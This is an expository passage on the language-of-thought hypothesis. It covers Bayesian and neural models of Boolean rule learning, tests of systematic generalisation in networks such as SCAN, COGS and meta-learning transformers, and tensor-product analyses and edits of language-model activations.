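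The first and second inventories are about 8 points apart, which is a likelihood ratio of about 4,000 to 1 if the scores are natural logarithms. The fitting relies on approximations, though, and when the researchers repeated it, the order of the top four changed, although those four stayed consistently ahead of the rest. A separate statistical test, which they think was probably too strict, found no reliable difference between the winner and any of the next four, including the one with only *and*, *or* and *not*. That inventory also predicts average difficulty better than the winner does. It therefore remains uncertain whether people have *iff* as a primitive in addition to the other three.

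The rules of combination are uncertain too. The first two inventories allow connectives to combine freely, while the third and fourth require every rule to have a fixed form. The form in the fourth is the one Goodman and colleagues assumed in 2008. Since the data don't distinguish between the four inventories, they don't show how people combine primitives.

For the remaining concepts, Piantadosi and colleagues added quantifiers to the richest Boolean inventory. The inventory better explained people's answers with first-order quantifiers such as "some object" and "every object", but adding second-order quantification, which is more powerful and can express "most", brought no improvement.

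### The best inventory compared and the one people have

The best-scoring inventory is only the best of those the researchers tried. None of their Boolean inventories had *xor* as a primitive. Because *xor* is the negation of *iff*, an inventory with *xor* in place of *iff* could express nearly the same concepts briefly and would presumably have scored about as well. The advantage of inventories with *iff* came mainly from concepts involving exclusive-or, and even there it was small. It would be more cautious to conclude that people may have some short way to express whether two features match, whatever symbol they use for it.

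The comparison also does not test the primitives for features, because every inventory had symbols for the colours, shapes and sizes that the experimenters had chosen. Someone might instead represent colour on a continuous scale, or treat "blue circle" as a single familiar kind.

Piantadosi and colleagues explain why we can't find the true inventory by including every candidate connective and discarding those with low fitted weights. In the winning inventory, *iff* and *implies* improved the fit despite their low weights, and there is no cutoff weight below which a mind lacks a connective.

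The scores also describe groups. Many individuals made mistakes for a while and then suddenly answered almost perfectly, as if they had found the rule. Because they did so at different times, the averages rose gradually. People may also have different inventories. If half of them had *xor* and half did not, the best single inventory for the group might be one that nobody has, such as one with a moderate weight on *xor*.

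Piantadosi and colleagues limit their conclusion to the primitives that come most naturally to people in tasks like theirs. People can understand *nand*, and might use it after the right preparation. This limited conclusion is easier to support than the inventory claim about thought in general, which requires that the same primitives appear in other kinds of thinking, or an explanation of why they don't.

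### Simulated learners with a known language

Carcassi and Szymanik (2023), in *The Boolean Language of Thought is recoverable from learning data*, studied whether any amount of learning data could identify the inventory. They invented learners whose language they knew, and a simulated experimenter tried to work out that language from the learners' answers.

Szymanik describes a set-up with four yes-or-no features and 358 candidate sets of connectives, each able to express every Boolean rule. In the first design, learners saw some members of a category and decided which other objects belonged to it. Each experiment had between 1 and 250 learners, who saw 1, 5, 10 or 15 examples and had a weak, medium or strong preference for short formulas. Trying all 72 combinations of these settings for each set of connectives took 25,776 simulated experiments. In the second design, learners judged each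 of the 16 objects in turn and received feedback, so they also had negative examples.

Recovery improved with more learners and with a stronger preference for short formulas. Without that preference, the choice of connectives would not affect what people learned, as long as both sets could express the same rules. In the second design, the experimenter could recover most languages when the preference was strong, and rarely settled on a wrong one. Choosing each object to be as informative as possible did not help.

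Carcassi and Szymanik conclude that the vast majority of Boolean languages are recoverable in principle, though this depends heavily on the design of the experiment. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe the same study much more pessimistically, writing that recovery worked only with few connectives, a strong preference for simplicity and a favourable design, and succeeded in well under one per cent of the simulated experiments. The two accounts may differ partly because they count different things, since a language can be recoverable under the best settings and still not be recovered in most experiments, including those with one learner and one example. That seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, because in the first design the success rate would be 1.2 per cent even if 300 languages were each recovered in just one of the 72 settings.

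Even the optimistic result depends on the simulated experimenter knowing that the true language is one of the 358, that all the learners share it, and that they learn by Bayes' rule with a preference for short formulas. A psychologist studying real people knows none of this, and Szymanik himself expects recovery to be much harder in reality.

The study also makes the results about *wudsy* harder to interpret. Languages with fewer connectives were easier to recover, but the inventory that scored highest on human data had five. If people have a rich inventory, learning experiments are less likely to identify it. Szymanik suggests that the language of thought hypothesis may be empirically productive only if the proposed languages are simple, and that researchers need better theory to narrow down the candidates.

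### Language models on the same task

The simulations leave out the possibility that people learn in some other way. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) tested language models on the *wudsy* task, with the objects described in words. Unlike the Bayesian models, these networks have no built-in list of logical primitives, although their training text is full of words such as "and" and "or".

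On the 112 rules in Loo and colleagues' version of the data, Gemma 7B, a fairly small model from 2024, labelled 79.5 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 77.4 per cent for people. Loo and colleagues then adjusted about 2 per cent of its parameters to match people's answers on one list for each rule, and tested it on the other list, as Piantadosi and colleagues had done with their models. The adjusted network explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in people's answers on the new lists. In a rule-by-rule comparison, it matched people significantly better than the Bayesian model with first-order quantifiers did.

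Flexibility alone doesn't easily explain the adjusted network's success on new data, though the network may be more flexible than the richest Boolean inventory, with about 140 million adjusted parameters (2 per cent of 7 billion) against 27. A version trained on the correct labels instead of people's answers was more accurate, at 92.7 per cent in the last quarter of the examples, but explained only 57.6 per cent of the variance. So the better fit did not come just from learning the rules. When Loo and colleagues left 20 rules out of the training, the fit on those rules was about as good as before. The good fit did not extend to rules about which colour was in the majority or minority, which none of the training rules involved. Training therefore seems to have changed something that several rules share, such as how readily the network uses a particular connective.

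GPT-4, a 2023 model, gave some indication of how a learner might solve the task without the expected primitives. When prompted to state its rules for the Boolean concepts, it produced rules that agreed with 96.3 per cent of its own labels. These tended to be long lists of cases. It gave "triangle or rectangle" for "not circle", and green or yellow circles for "circle and not blue". It found none of the three exclusive-or rules, which the Bayesian model expressed easily with *iff*. People may also add cases as new examples require them, instead of searching for a short formula. The data don't rule this out, because Piantadosi and colleagues found their participants' own descriptions too ambiguous to analyse.

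Loo and colleagues consider their evidence about primitives inconclusive. Their network fits people better than the Bayesian model does, but it might differ from that model in its connectives, its learning procedure, or both. The better fit counts against the view that Piantadosi and colleagues have the right combination of inventory and learning procedure. It doesn't reveal the right inventory, and nobody has yet identified one by examining the network's internals.

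Other work with neural networks weakens the inference that people who learn rules with short formulas more easily must have formulas in their heads. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, taught language models made-up words for quantities, such as "between 5 and 10". As the number of operators in the shortest formula rose from one to five, the average accuracy of one model fell from 83 to 66 per cent and that of a larger one from 90 to 74. An earlier paper by Carcassi and Szymanik, *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (2022), found that networks and logical formulas make similar predictions about how hard Boolean categories are to learn, though the agreement varies with the connectives in the language. If rules with longer formulas are harder for a network to learn even when it hasn't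 been given a language of formulas, the same might be true of people, so Feldman's finding is weaker evidence for a mental language than it seemed.

### Ease of learning as a thermometer

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose measuring how easy meanings are to learn without choosing primitives. They train networks on many possible meanings and record how quickly the networks learn each one. They compare the networks to thermometers and ease of learning to warmth.

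Their main application is to quantifiers, words such as "some" and "most". If most people in Seattle like hiking, then most of them like going outdoors, because hiking is a way of going outdoors. Quantifiers that always allow this kind of replacement, or always allow the reverse, are called monotone, and linguists have argued that all simple quantifier words in the world's languages are monotone. Networks learn "at least 4" and "at most 3" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2", which is not monotone. In a larger sample, ease of learning predicted how monotone a quantifier was much better than the length of its shortest formula did, and formula length added very little once ease of learning was in the analysis.

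This is a reasonable way to explain which meanings get words of their own, and it avoids defending a list of primitives. It may still involve arbitrary choices, because someone has to decide how to present each situation to the network, much as one has to encode a meaning before measuring its Kolmogorov complexity. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik reply that the assumptions behind networks are less specific to a particular subject, and that two very different kinds of network put quantifiers in largely the same order.

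They conjecture that all sufficiently general learners would agree on this order for the meanings that human languages use, apart from small differences like the constant in the invariance theorem. They admit that the conjecture is false for arbitrary meanings, since mathematicians have proved that no learner is best at everything. They also acknowledge that working out where it holds is the central problem for their programme.

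If they are right, anyone's primitives become harder to recover from learning data, because a learner with *xor* and a learner without it would find much the same meanings easy. Only the small differences that the conjecture allows could distinguish them, and the top four inventories for *wudsy* are already too close for the data to separate.

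## What systematic behaviour shows about an AI system

Language models can learn rules much as people do, without a built-in list of logical primitives. If such a system also handles new combinations correctly, one might infer that its internal representations have recombinable parts, as Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred about people. One advantage of studying networks is that researchers who train a network themselves know exactly which sentences it has learned from.

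### Behaviour and representations

Behavioural systematicity is correct performance on new combinations of familiar elements. Representational systematicity is recombinable structure in a system's internal representations. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers who claim to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn usually measure behaviour, although Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about representations. How much a test result shows about representations depends on whether the test is valid, meaning that only a systematic system could pass it.

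Success on an invalid test is no evidence of systematic representations. Psychologists have run into this problem with a task in which an animal sees two matching shapes and then has to choose another matching pair over a mismatched one. Some animals turned out to be responding only to how much variety there was in a set of items, without the grasp of "same" and "different" that the task seems to require.

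For anyone who accepts Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that only systematic representations would produce systematic behaviour, success on a valid test is evidence that a network has such representations. Their opponents reject that argument, so Vegner and colleagues think proving that a network has them requires examining its internals. A network that passed a valid test without systematic representations would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

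A system that fails a valid test may lack systematic representations, or it may have them and be unable to use them. A young child may know that a hidden toy still exists but not look for it because something has distracted her. Similarly, one component of a network may build a well-structured representation that another component garbles before the network gives its answer.

### Hadley's three levels

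Judging whether a test is valid requires knowing how its sentences differ from those in the training data. In 1994, Hadley proposed three levels of systematicity based on this difference. The example of weak systematicity below comes from Vegner and colleagues, and the other two examples are variations on it.

| Level | Training sentences | Test sentence | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | John loves Mary. Jim loves John. Mary loves Jim. | Mary loves John. | Only the combination, since Mary has already been a subject and John an object |
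| Quasi | The same three, and: John knows that Jim loves Mary. | Jim knows that Mary loves John. | Mary has been a subject, but only in a simple sentence |
| Strong | John loves Mary. John loves Jim. Jim loves Mary. | Mary loves John. | Mary has never been a subject, and John has never been an object |

The weak and strong tests use the same sentence, so the level a system reaches depends on its training data as well as its abilities. Only the strong test should detect a network with unrelated features for John as lover and John as beloved, because the network would have had no chance to learn the second feature. Chalmers's network for turning active sentences into passive ones was given only a weak test.

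### Turning left and jumping

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that use 13 English words. Each command has one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump thrice" means JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means turning left and then jumping. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and split the commands between training and testing in three ways, the last of which they ran with two different verbs.

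| Test commands | Best average accuracy | Level, according to Vegner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20 per cent of all commands | 99.8% | Weak |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% | At least quasi |
| Longer commands with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% | Strong, but without embedded clauses |
| Longer commands with "turn left", after training on "turn left" only by itself | 90.3% | The same |

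The networks needed little systematicity to succeed on random commands, because even a random 2 per cent of the commands probably includes every simple command in every position where it can occur. The result for "turn left" is also weaker evidence of systematicity than it appears. Turning left is part of many other commands, such as "walk left", so the training data often combined that action with others, whereas jumping appeared only by itself.

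One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", the kind of gap Fodor and Pylyshyn said we never find in people. Accuracy rose gradually with exposure to longer commands containing "jump". After training on 32 of them, the best network got 88.4 per cent of the others right.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Bastings and colleagues replied in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. Vegner and colleagues cite that paper for the claim that simple modelling tricks are enough for a good score. Convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, soon did better than recurrent ones. But according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the convolutional networks' errors were unsystematic, which suggests they hadn't fully mastered any of the rules.

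### Rewriting the answers

COGS (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is a test that asks networks to translate English sentences into logical formulas. In the hardest part, the training sentences have phrases like "on the table" only in their objects, as in "Emma ate the cake on the table". The network then has to translate sentences with such phrases in the subject, such as "The cake on the table burned". *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) lists nine earlier models, all of which scored zero on this part.

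This looks like failure on a valid test, and Vegner and colleagues agree that COGS requires strong systematicity. But Wu and colleagues found that much of the difficulty came from how the formulas were written. COGS labels each thing by the position of its word in the sentence, counting from zero, so the cat in "A cat rolled Lina" is x_1. The "x" and the underscore carry no information because they appear in every label. Another part of COGS tests whether a network that has seen a name only by itself can handle it as a grammatical object. Deleting the "x" and underscore from every formula, which left the meanings unchanged, raised accuracy on that part from 62.4 to 81.1 per cent for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

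The position labels also interfered with "The cake on the table burned". Phrases like "on the table" had always come late in a sentence, so the network had only attached them to nouns with high position numbers. Wu and colleagues added training sentences that began with the object, such as "The box in the tent Emma was lended", and scattered the word "um" through some of them to shift the numbers. The transformer's accuracy rose from zero to 20.5 per cent. It reached 82.7 per cent when they instead added sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", but this made the test less demanding because the network had now seen subjects with descriptive phrases attached.

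The original format also made some things too easy. In ReCOGS, their revised test, Wu and colleagues replaced the position labels with random numbers, and networks scored lower on it overall than on COGS. The researchers also question whether the hardest part is fair, since someone who had heard such phrases only in objects might reasonably conclude that the language doesn't allow them in subjects. A low score on COGS is therefore weak evidence that a network can't interpret new sentences.

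### Practice at learning new languages

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) compares a network with people on the same task. Lake and Baroni taught 25 people an invented language in which four words stood for coloured circles and three were instructions. If "dax" means red and "wif" means green, then "dax fep" means three red circles, "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, and "dax kiki wif" means green, red. After studying 14 examples, the participants had to work out what ten new phrases meant.

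The network was a transformer with about 1.4 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 small language-learning problems, each with its own randomly generated rules. For each problem, the network received the examples and a new phrase together, and had to produce the right circles. This is called meta-learning because it trains the network to learn. The network's connections stayed fixed after training, so it could learn about a new language only from the examples it was given. The training answers included the kinds of errors people make, at about the same rate.

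| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers that were longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that turned each word into one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors on "kiki" phrases that kept the circles in the order of the words | 23.3% | 13.8% |

When the best version of the network always gave its most probable answer, it was right every time. Similar training reduced the error rate on longer SCAN commands with "jump" from 99.27 to 0.22 per cent. It didn't help with SCAN commands that needed longer action sequences or with the new sentence structures in COGS, where every answer was still wrong.

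Lake and Baroni's comparison of models doesn't show that people solve the task without symbols, although they concluded that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to people's answers, so scores closer to zero are better. The network scored −358.1. A symbolic model that works out the correct rules, but sometimes lapses in the ways people do, scored −357.2. The likelihood ratio is about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the symbolic model, but Lake and Baroni treat much larger differences as ties.

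In a second task, people guessed what phrases meant without seeing any examples. The network predicted their guesses much better than the symbolic model did, with a score of −693.1 against −1,008.5. But the network had trained on other participants' guesses, while the symbolic model had only three built-in biases and couldn't adapt to anything else in the data.

### Whether the 2023 network was systematic

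Lake and Baroni tested the network on problems whose rules did not match those of any training problem. But *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) reports that 179 of the 200 problems set aside for checking the network used a combination of instructions it had already practised under different names. The network might therefore have memorised the combinations and learned only to work out which word stood for which instruction.

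They also found problems on which the network did badly. On the worst, it got 41 per cent of answers right and often treated the word for "twice" as if it meant "thrice". Only one example contained the word for "twice", and it also contained the word for "thrice". Woydt and colleagues argue that a systematic learner can make mistakes but should make them consistently, as it would if it had misunderstood a rule. They apparently tested the version that Lake and Baroni had trained to make human-like errors, which could explain some inconsistency but probably not a success rate as low as 41 per cent.

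Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, avoided this problem by testing the version trained only on correct answers. They kept the rules and examples that Lake and Baroni had used with people and changed only the phrase to translate. Of 100 randomly generated phrases, the network got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours, 25 wrong under every assignment, and the other 24 right only under some. On one phrase, it was right in 62 per cent of cases when a word it had seen only by itself meant green, but in 16 per cent when that word meant yellow.

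The network also had trouble with unfamiliar instructions. It could learn a word for repeating a circle a specific number of times if that number was between two and eight, the range covered in its training, but not if it was one or nine. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any instructions that produced four circles, it couldn't reliably learn to repeat a circle four times. They expect people would have no difficulty with this, but nobody has tested it.

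Lake and Baroni acknowledged in 2023 that their method doesn't automatically extend to kinds of generalisation that the network hasn't practised. This makes it hard to assign the network one of Hadley's levels. If the training set is the 14 examples in a problem, the network passes a strong test, because it uses a word with instructions after seeing that word only by itself. If the training set is all 100,000 problems, the network has seen the same word used with instructions many times and has practised exactly this kind of generalisation. Both descriptions are accurate, but on the second, its success is much weaker evidence that it represents words independently of their roles. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) extended the method to spatial puzzles, which shows that it isn't limited to invented languages, but the ambiguity remains.

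Goodale and Mascarenhas also repeat Fodor and Pylyshyn's point that systematic behaviour in a network doesn't explain why all human minds are systematic. That objection would apply even if the network got everything right.

### Systematic networks and human symbols

In *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), Russin and colleagues describe Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge as a dilemma: either networks can't match people's ability to combine ideas, or they match it by implementing a classical symbolic system. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue that networks now show the abilities that once seemed to require symbols. Language models can prove in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have appeared in their training data. About 67 per cent of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a model from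 2019, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data.

People are less systematic than symbolic models. They often judge an argument valid because they believe its conclusion, and language models do the same. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that behaviour once taken as a sign of symbolic processing no longer favours a symbolic account of how people think, though they accept that logic and grammar may still best describe the problems that minds solve.

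Bayes' rule helps show how far this argument goes. In the earlier example, a structured mind had a 0.5 probability (*w*) of being systematic and an unstructured one had a 0.01 probability (*v*), so the likelihood ratio in favour of structure, *w*/*v*, was 50. If the success of networks persuades us to raise *v* to 0.25, the ratio falls to 2. Systematic behaviour favours neither view only if *v* rises to equal *w*, which makes the ratio 1.

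Griffiths and colleagues are right that *v* should rise, but some of the facts they mention are reasons to raise it less than they do. *v* should concern minds that develop roughly as ours do. Large language models learn from trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps 10 to 100 million, and networks trained on only as much language as a child hears don't yet have strong symbolic abilities. The successful networks have also learned from language, computer code and mathematics, which are symbolic systems. Children learn from language too, but people had to be systematic enough to develop languages in the first place.

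The other half of the dilemma is that if the successful networks implement symbols, they are not examples of unstructured minds, and their success gives us no reason to raise *v*. Suppose researchers train 100 networks on childlike experience and 50 become systematic. They then find that 45 of those 50 build their representations from recombinable parts, while none of the unsystematic ones do. Only 5 of the 55 networks without parts are systematic, so *v* is about 0.09. All 45 networks with parts are systematic, so *w* is 1, and the ratio is 11 to 1 in favour of parts. If only 10 of the systematic networks had parts, *v* would be 40/90, or about 0.44, and the ratio would be 2.25 to 1. The networks behave the same way in both cases, so we can't work out from behaviour alone which ratio to use.

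Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether networks implement symbols, and suspect that the answer is between yes and no. One intermediate possibility, suggested by Chalmers, is that networks have representations with parts but compute with individual units that have no meaning of their own. If so, systematic behaviour in people would still support a representational language of thought, but it would no longer be good evidence for a computational one.

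### Scores in 2026

The behaviour of AI systems has improved a great deal since these arguments began. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles, each with a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *GPT-5.6 Series* (July 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 92.5 per cent.

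Networks no longer fail such puzzles as they once did, and the errors of a tiny network from 2023 are little evidence of what current systems can do. But the new score doesn't correspond to any of Hadley's levels. Vegner and colleagues point out that the original ARC puzzles allow for new uses of familiar concepts, but that no systematic description exists of how their designer constructed them. Nobody can therefore say objectively which level a puzzle requires, and the same seems to be true of ARC-AGI-2.

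Even a full description of the puzzles would not show how strong a test they are, because outsiders don't know what the large models have trained on. "Mary loves John" can be a weak test or a strong one, depending on which sentences the model saw in training. Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising the same combinations of rules in other puzzles. Lake and Baroni's 179 problems were new by the researchers' own standard, but the model had already practised those combinations of rules in other problems.

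Suppose a model that can combine rules in ways it has never practised has a 0.9 probability of scoring above 90 per cent on a test. A model that lacks this ability but has practised most of the combinations in the test might have a 0.6 probability. A score above 90 per cent then favours the ability by only 1.5 to 1. If we knew that none of the combinations had occurred in training, a model without the ability might have a 0.05 probability of scoring that high, and the same score would favour the ability by 18 to 1.

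Testers can make sure that a word is new by inventing it, but a large model's training data contain many invented words, so the model may have had a lot of practice at using such words in new positions. Vegner and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity to networks they have trained themselves. Those networks are mostly far smaller than the ones with the best scores.

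## Finding compositional structure in a network's activations

Researchers can record the activity of every unit in an artificial network, change any part of it and run the same input again. This lets them look for recombinable parts directly instead of inferring them from correct answers. But the recordings are just long lists of numbers, and different ways of examining them support different conclusions.

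### What is present and what the network uses

A probe is a small model that researchers train to identify a property from a network's internal activity. Frankland and Greene's classifiers did this with brain activity. In the four-unit code for who loves whom, a probe would learn to identify the lover by adding units 3 and 4. If the probe also identifies the lover correctly for new sentences, the activity contains that information.

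Even if a probe can find information in a network's activations, the network may not use it. A powerful enough probe could work out the reversed list ZMQ from the input QMZ, even if the network has never reversed anything. A simple probe avoids this problem, but it can still find information that later stages of the network don't use.

In *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024) built tasks from a few independent components, trained transformers on some of the combinations and tested them on others. Probes showed that the networks' activations encoded the right variables for the new combinations, but the networks failed to use them. They succeeded only when the researchers added a bottleneck that separated inferring the task from performing it. The networks that failed are an example of what Vegner and colleagues warned about,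 a system that has a good representation but can't use it. The probe result supports the constituent claim, but the failures count against the operation claim for new combinations.

An intervention is a change to a network's internal activity, made to see how its output changes. The four-unit code for "John loves Mary" is 2, 0, 0, 2. Subtracting the pattern for Mary as the beloved (1, −1, −1, 1) and adding the pattern for John as the beloved (1, −1, 1, −1) gives 2, 0, 2, 0, which is the code for "John loves John". If the network now answers "John" when asked whom John loves, the part of the code that changed helps cause its answers.

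A network with unrelated patterns for John as lover and John as beloved could also pass this test if the researchers had learned both patterns. To rule that out, they can try to predict the pattern for a combination they left out of their analysis. Researchers could do the same with the agent and patient patterns in brains.

### A network that reverses lists

McCoy and colleagues use interventions and left-out combinations to test whether networks learn tensor product codes without anyone designing them to. Their method, DISCOVER, first appeared in a 2019 paper, *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, which applied it to recurrent networks and to models that turn sentences into vectors. It has three steps:

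1. Record the vector that the network produces for each input.
2. Specify which fillers and roles each input contains, and fit a tensor product model to the recorded vectors. The fitting finds a vector for each filler and role, along with a final transformation that can stretch, rotate and shift the whole code.
3. Substitute the model's vector for the network's own, let the rest of the network run, and count how often the entire output is correct.

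The final transformation allows for codes that have the same structure but use different coordinates, much as the same height can be given in feet or metres.

Their first example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the list into a vector of 64 numbers, and the other half, the decoder, produces the reversed list from that vector alone. All ten copies that McCoy and colleagues trained got every new test list right, so the vector must encode both the letters and their order. To find out how, McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes, which are hypotheses about what counts as a position:

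| Role scheme | Role of M in the list QMZC | Number of roles | Correct outputs after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | second | 6 | few |
| From the right | third from last | 6 | nearly as many as with both |
| From both ends | second from the left and third from the right | 21 | at least 99.98% in every copy |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 | fewer than with both ends |
| No positions | present | 1 | few |

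Counting from the right suits this task because the last letter has to come out first. The failures matter as much as the successes, because they show that the method can't fit just any code. For example, if roles count from the left, the codes must obey this equation:

```
code(QMZ) − code(QS) + code(VS) = code(VMZ)
```

Subtracting the code for QS and adding the code for VS replaces Q with V in first place, and the S cancels out. We would not expect this in a network that stored each list as a separate item. The number of adjustable vectors doesn't explain the results either, since the neighbour scheme has 35 times as many roles as the best scheme but does worse.

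McCoy and colleagues repeated the analysis with four types of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. With roles counted from both ends, average accuracy after substitution was 97.3 per cent in the worst of the twelve cases and above 99 per cent in the rest. As a control, they trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, which makes the original order irrelevant. The scheme without positions now fitted reasonably well, so the method doesn't find positional structure in every network.

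These results support a weak version of the constituent claim, that the network's representation of the whole list encodes each letter in its place. They don't show which role scheme the network uses. A scheme that counts positions from both ends will also fit a network that counts only from the left, because the extra information can go unused. The parts might also be indivisible items such as "M-second", equivalent to Fodor and Pylyshyn's "John-agent".

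### Full stops in seven language models

A language model represents a sentence with many vectors, one at every layer for each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). But in most language models information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the full stop is the first place where the model could represent the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues recorded the vectors for full stops at five layers in each of seven models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b.

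First they trained separate decoders to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's vector. The decoders were always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", even though any of 80 nouns could be the subject or the object. For lists of three to five nouns, more than 85 per cent of the reconstructions were exact in most cases. The decoders also usually reconstructed more than half of a set of complex sentences, where a single wrong word counted as failure.

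McCoy and colleagues then gave these decoders the tensor product model's vectors instead. Accuracy stayed perfect for the simple sentences when the roles were subject, verb and object. For lists, defining each word's role by its position counted from both ends took only 12 roles and did about as well as the real vectors. Using the previous word as the role did much worse, even with 301 roles.

For complex sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar. This was still true when McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. The activations at the full stop therefore seem to encode mainly word order, and a decoder can derive the grammar from that.

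The decoders also did better with the substitute vectors than with the real ones they had trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, a model whose parameters OpenAI released in 2025, accuracy rose from 71 to 96 per cent. McCoy and colleagues take this as support for Smolensky's view that networks only approximate symbolic structure. On their interpretation, the real vectors contain the structure plus some noise, and the substitutes contain only the structure. This is plausible, but the tensor product model also has the advantage of building its vectors from the actual words and positions, some of which the language model may have lost by the time it reaches the full stop. The apparent noise may also be information that the language model uses to predict what comes next, even if it doesn't help a decoder reconstruct the sentence.

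The full-stop results say nothing about whether the language models use this structure, because the decoders were new networks that the researchers had added.

### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar

McCoy and colleagues tested whether a language model uses the structure itself by giving GPT-OSS six tasks in four domains. The model evaluated arithmetic expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3, chose conclusions that followed from two premises, predicted the output of short computer programs, and changed sentences into passives, questions or the present tense. The researchers replaced the model's vectors for the variable parts of the input at all 25 layers, kept its own vectors for the instructions, and had it answer.

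McCoy and colleagues compared schemes that differed in whether each token's vector encoded only that token or all the earlier ones too, and in whether the roles were simple positions or specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object". In all six tasks, the best scheme encoded each token and its predecessors together and used task-specific roles. With this scheme, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own. The scheme also had the most roles in five of the tasks, but they report evidence that the number of roles doesn't explain its success.

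They count correct answers, not answers that match those GPT-OSS gives without the substitution. This matters little for arithmetic, where GPT-OSS was right more than 96 per cent of the time, but it scored only 76 per cent on logic. If the original and substituted versions both score 76 per cent, they might both be right on as few as 52 per cent of the problems. A good score on the logic problems is therefore weaker evidence that the substitution preserved GPT-OSS's behaviour.

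### Moving an adjective

If GPT-OSS represents the adjective in "The spy helped the clever poet" as one part of the whole, it should be possible to move that part. McCoy and colleagues subtracted the pattern for *clever* as an adjective describing the object and added the pattern for *clever* as an adjective describing the subject. If the edit works, GPT-OSS should respond as though the input were "The clever spy helped the poet".

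They tried 31 types of edit, which gave the intended answer 90.3 per cent of the time on average. These are some of the results:

| Edit | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Change a number, such as the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 | Arithmetic | 97.8% |
| Swap the positions of two numbers | Arithmetic | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | Code | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | Code | 95% |
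| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | Present tense | 98% |
| Move a phrase such as "near the gardener" in the same way | Present tense | 89.2% |
| Move a clause such as "who advised the painter" in the same way | Present tense | 95.8% |

Most of these are above the average, so some of the other types must have done worse. Still, changing the 3 to an 8 in the first example should change the answer from −14 to −34, and an edit that merely disrupted the network would very rarely produce exactly −34.

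McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the vectors at the affected word's own position. Changing one word or number into another worked almost as well as before, but moving a word to a new role worked much less well. So GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word's position and to spread information about how the words fit together over many positions. In another test, edits that respected a sentence's grammar usually worked, while edits that respected only its word order usually failed. This is evidence against the idea that the edits just shift words along a line.

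This is the best evidence so far that processes in a language model respond to how its representations are built from parts, as the operation claim requires. It also bears on Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that parts which aren't physically present can't have effects. Each edit changes every number in the vector, so no separate group of units encodes the adjective, yet removing the adjective's contribution changes the answer in the right way. This fits a representational language of thought better than a computational one, as Chalmers defines them.

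The edits don't show what procedure GPT-OSS follows. McCoy and colleagues say they study the structure of finished representations, and they don't claim that networks build them by multiplying filler and role vectors. A simple symbolic program could do each of their tasks perfectly, so ordinary conversation may involve much less structure of this kind.

### Combinations left out of the analysis

This evidence doesn't yet rule out indivisible parts. McCoy and colleagues might have fitted the tensor product model with one vector for *clever* describing the subject and an unrelated one for *clever* describing the object, and the edits would have worked just as well. So they fitted the model again without certain combinations. For example, the new fitting data included lists with C in other places and lists with other letters in third place, but no lists with C in third place. They then tested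 the model on lists with C in third place.

They compared its accuracy with the best accuracy possible if the network had no regular way of combining letters with positions. Suppose three of the six letters in a list are in positions where the model hasn't seen them. One could place the other three correctly but would have to guess the order of these three. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, so the chance of success is 1 in 6. With *n* unfamiliar combinations, the chance is 1 in *n*!, or 1 in 24 for four.

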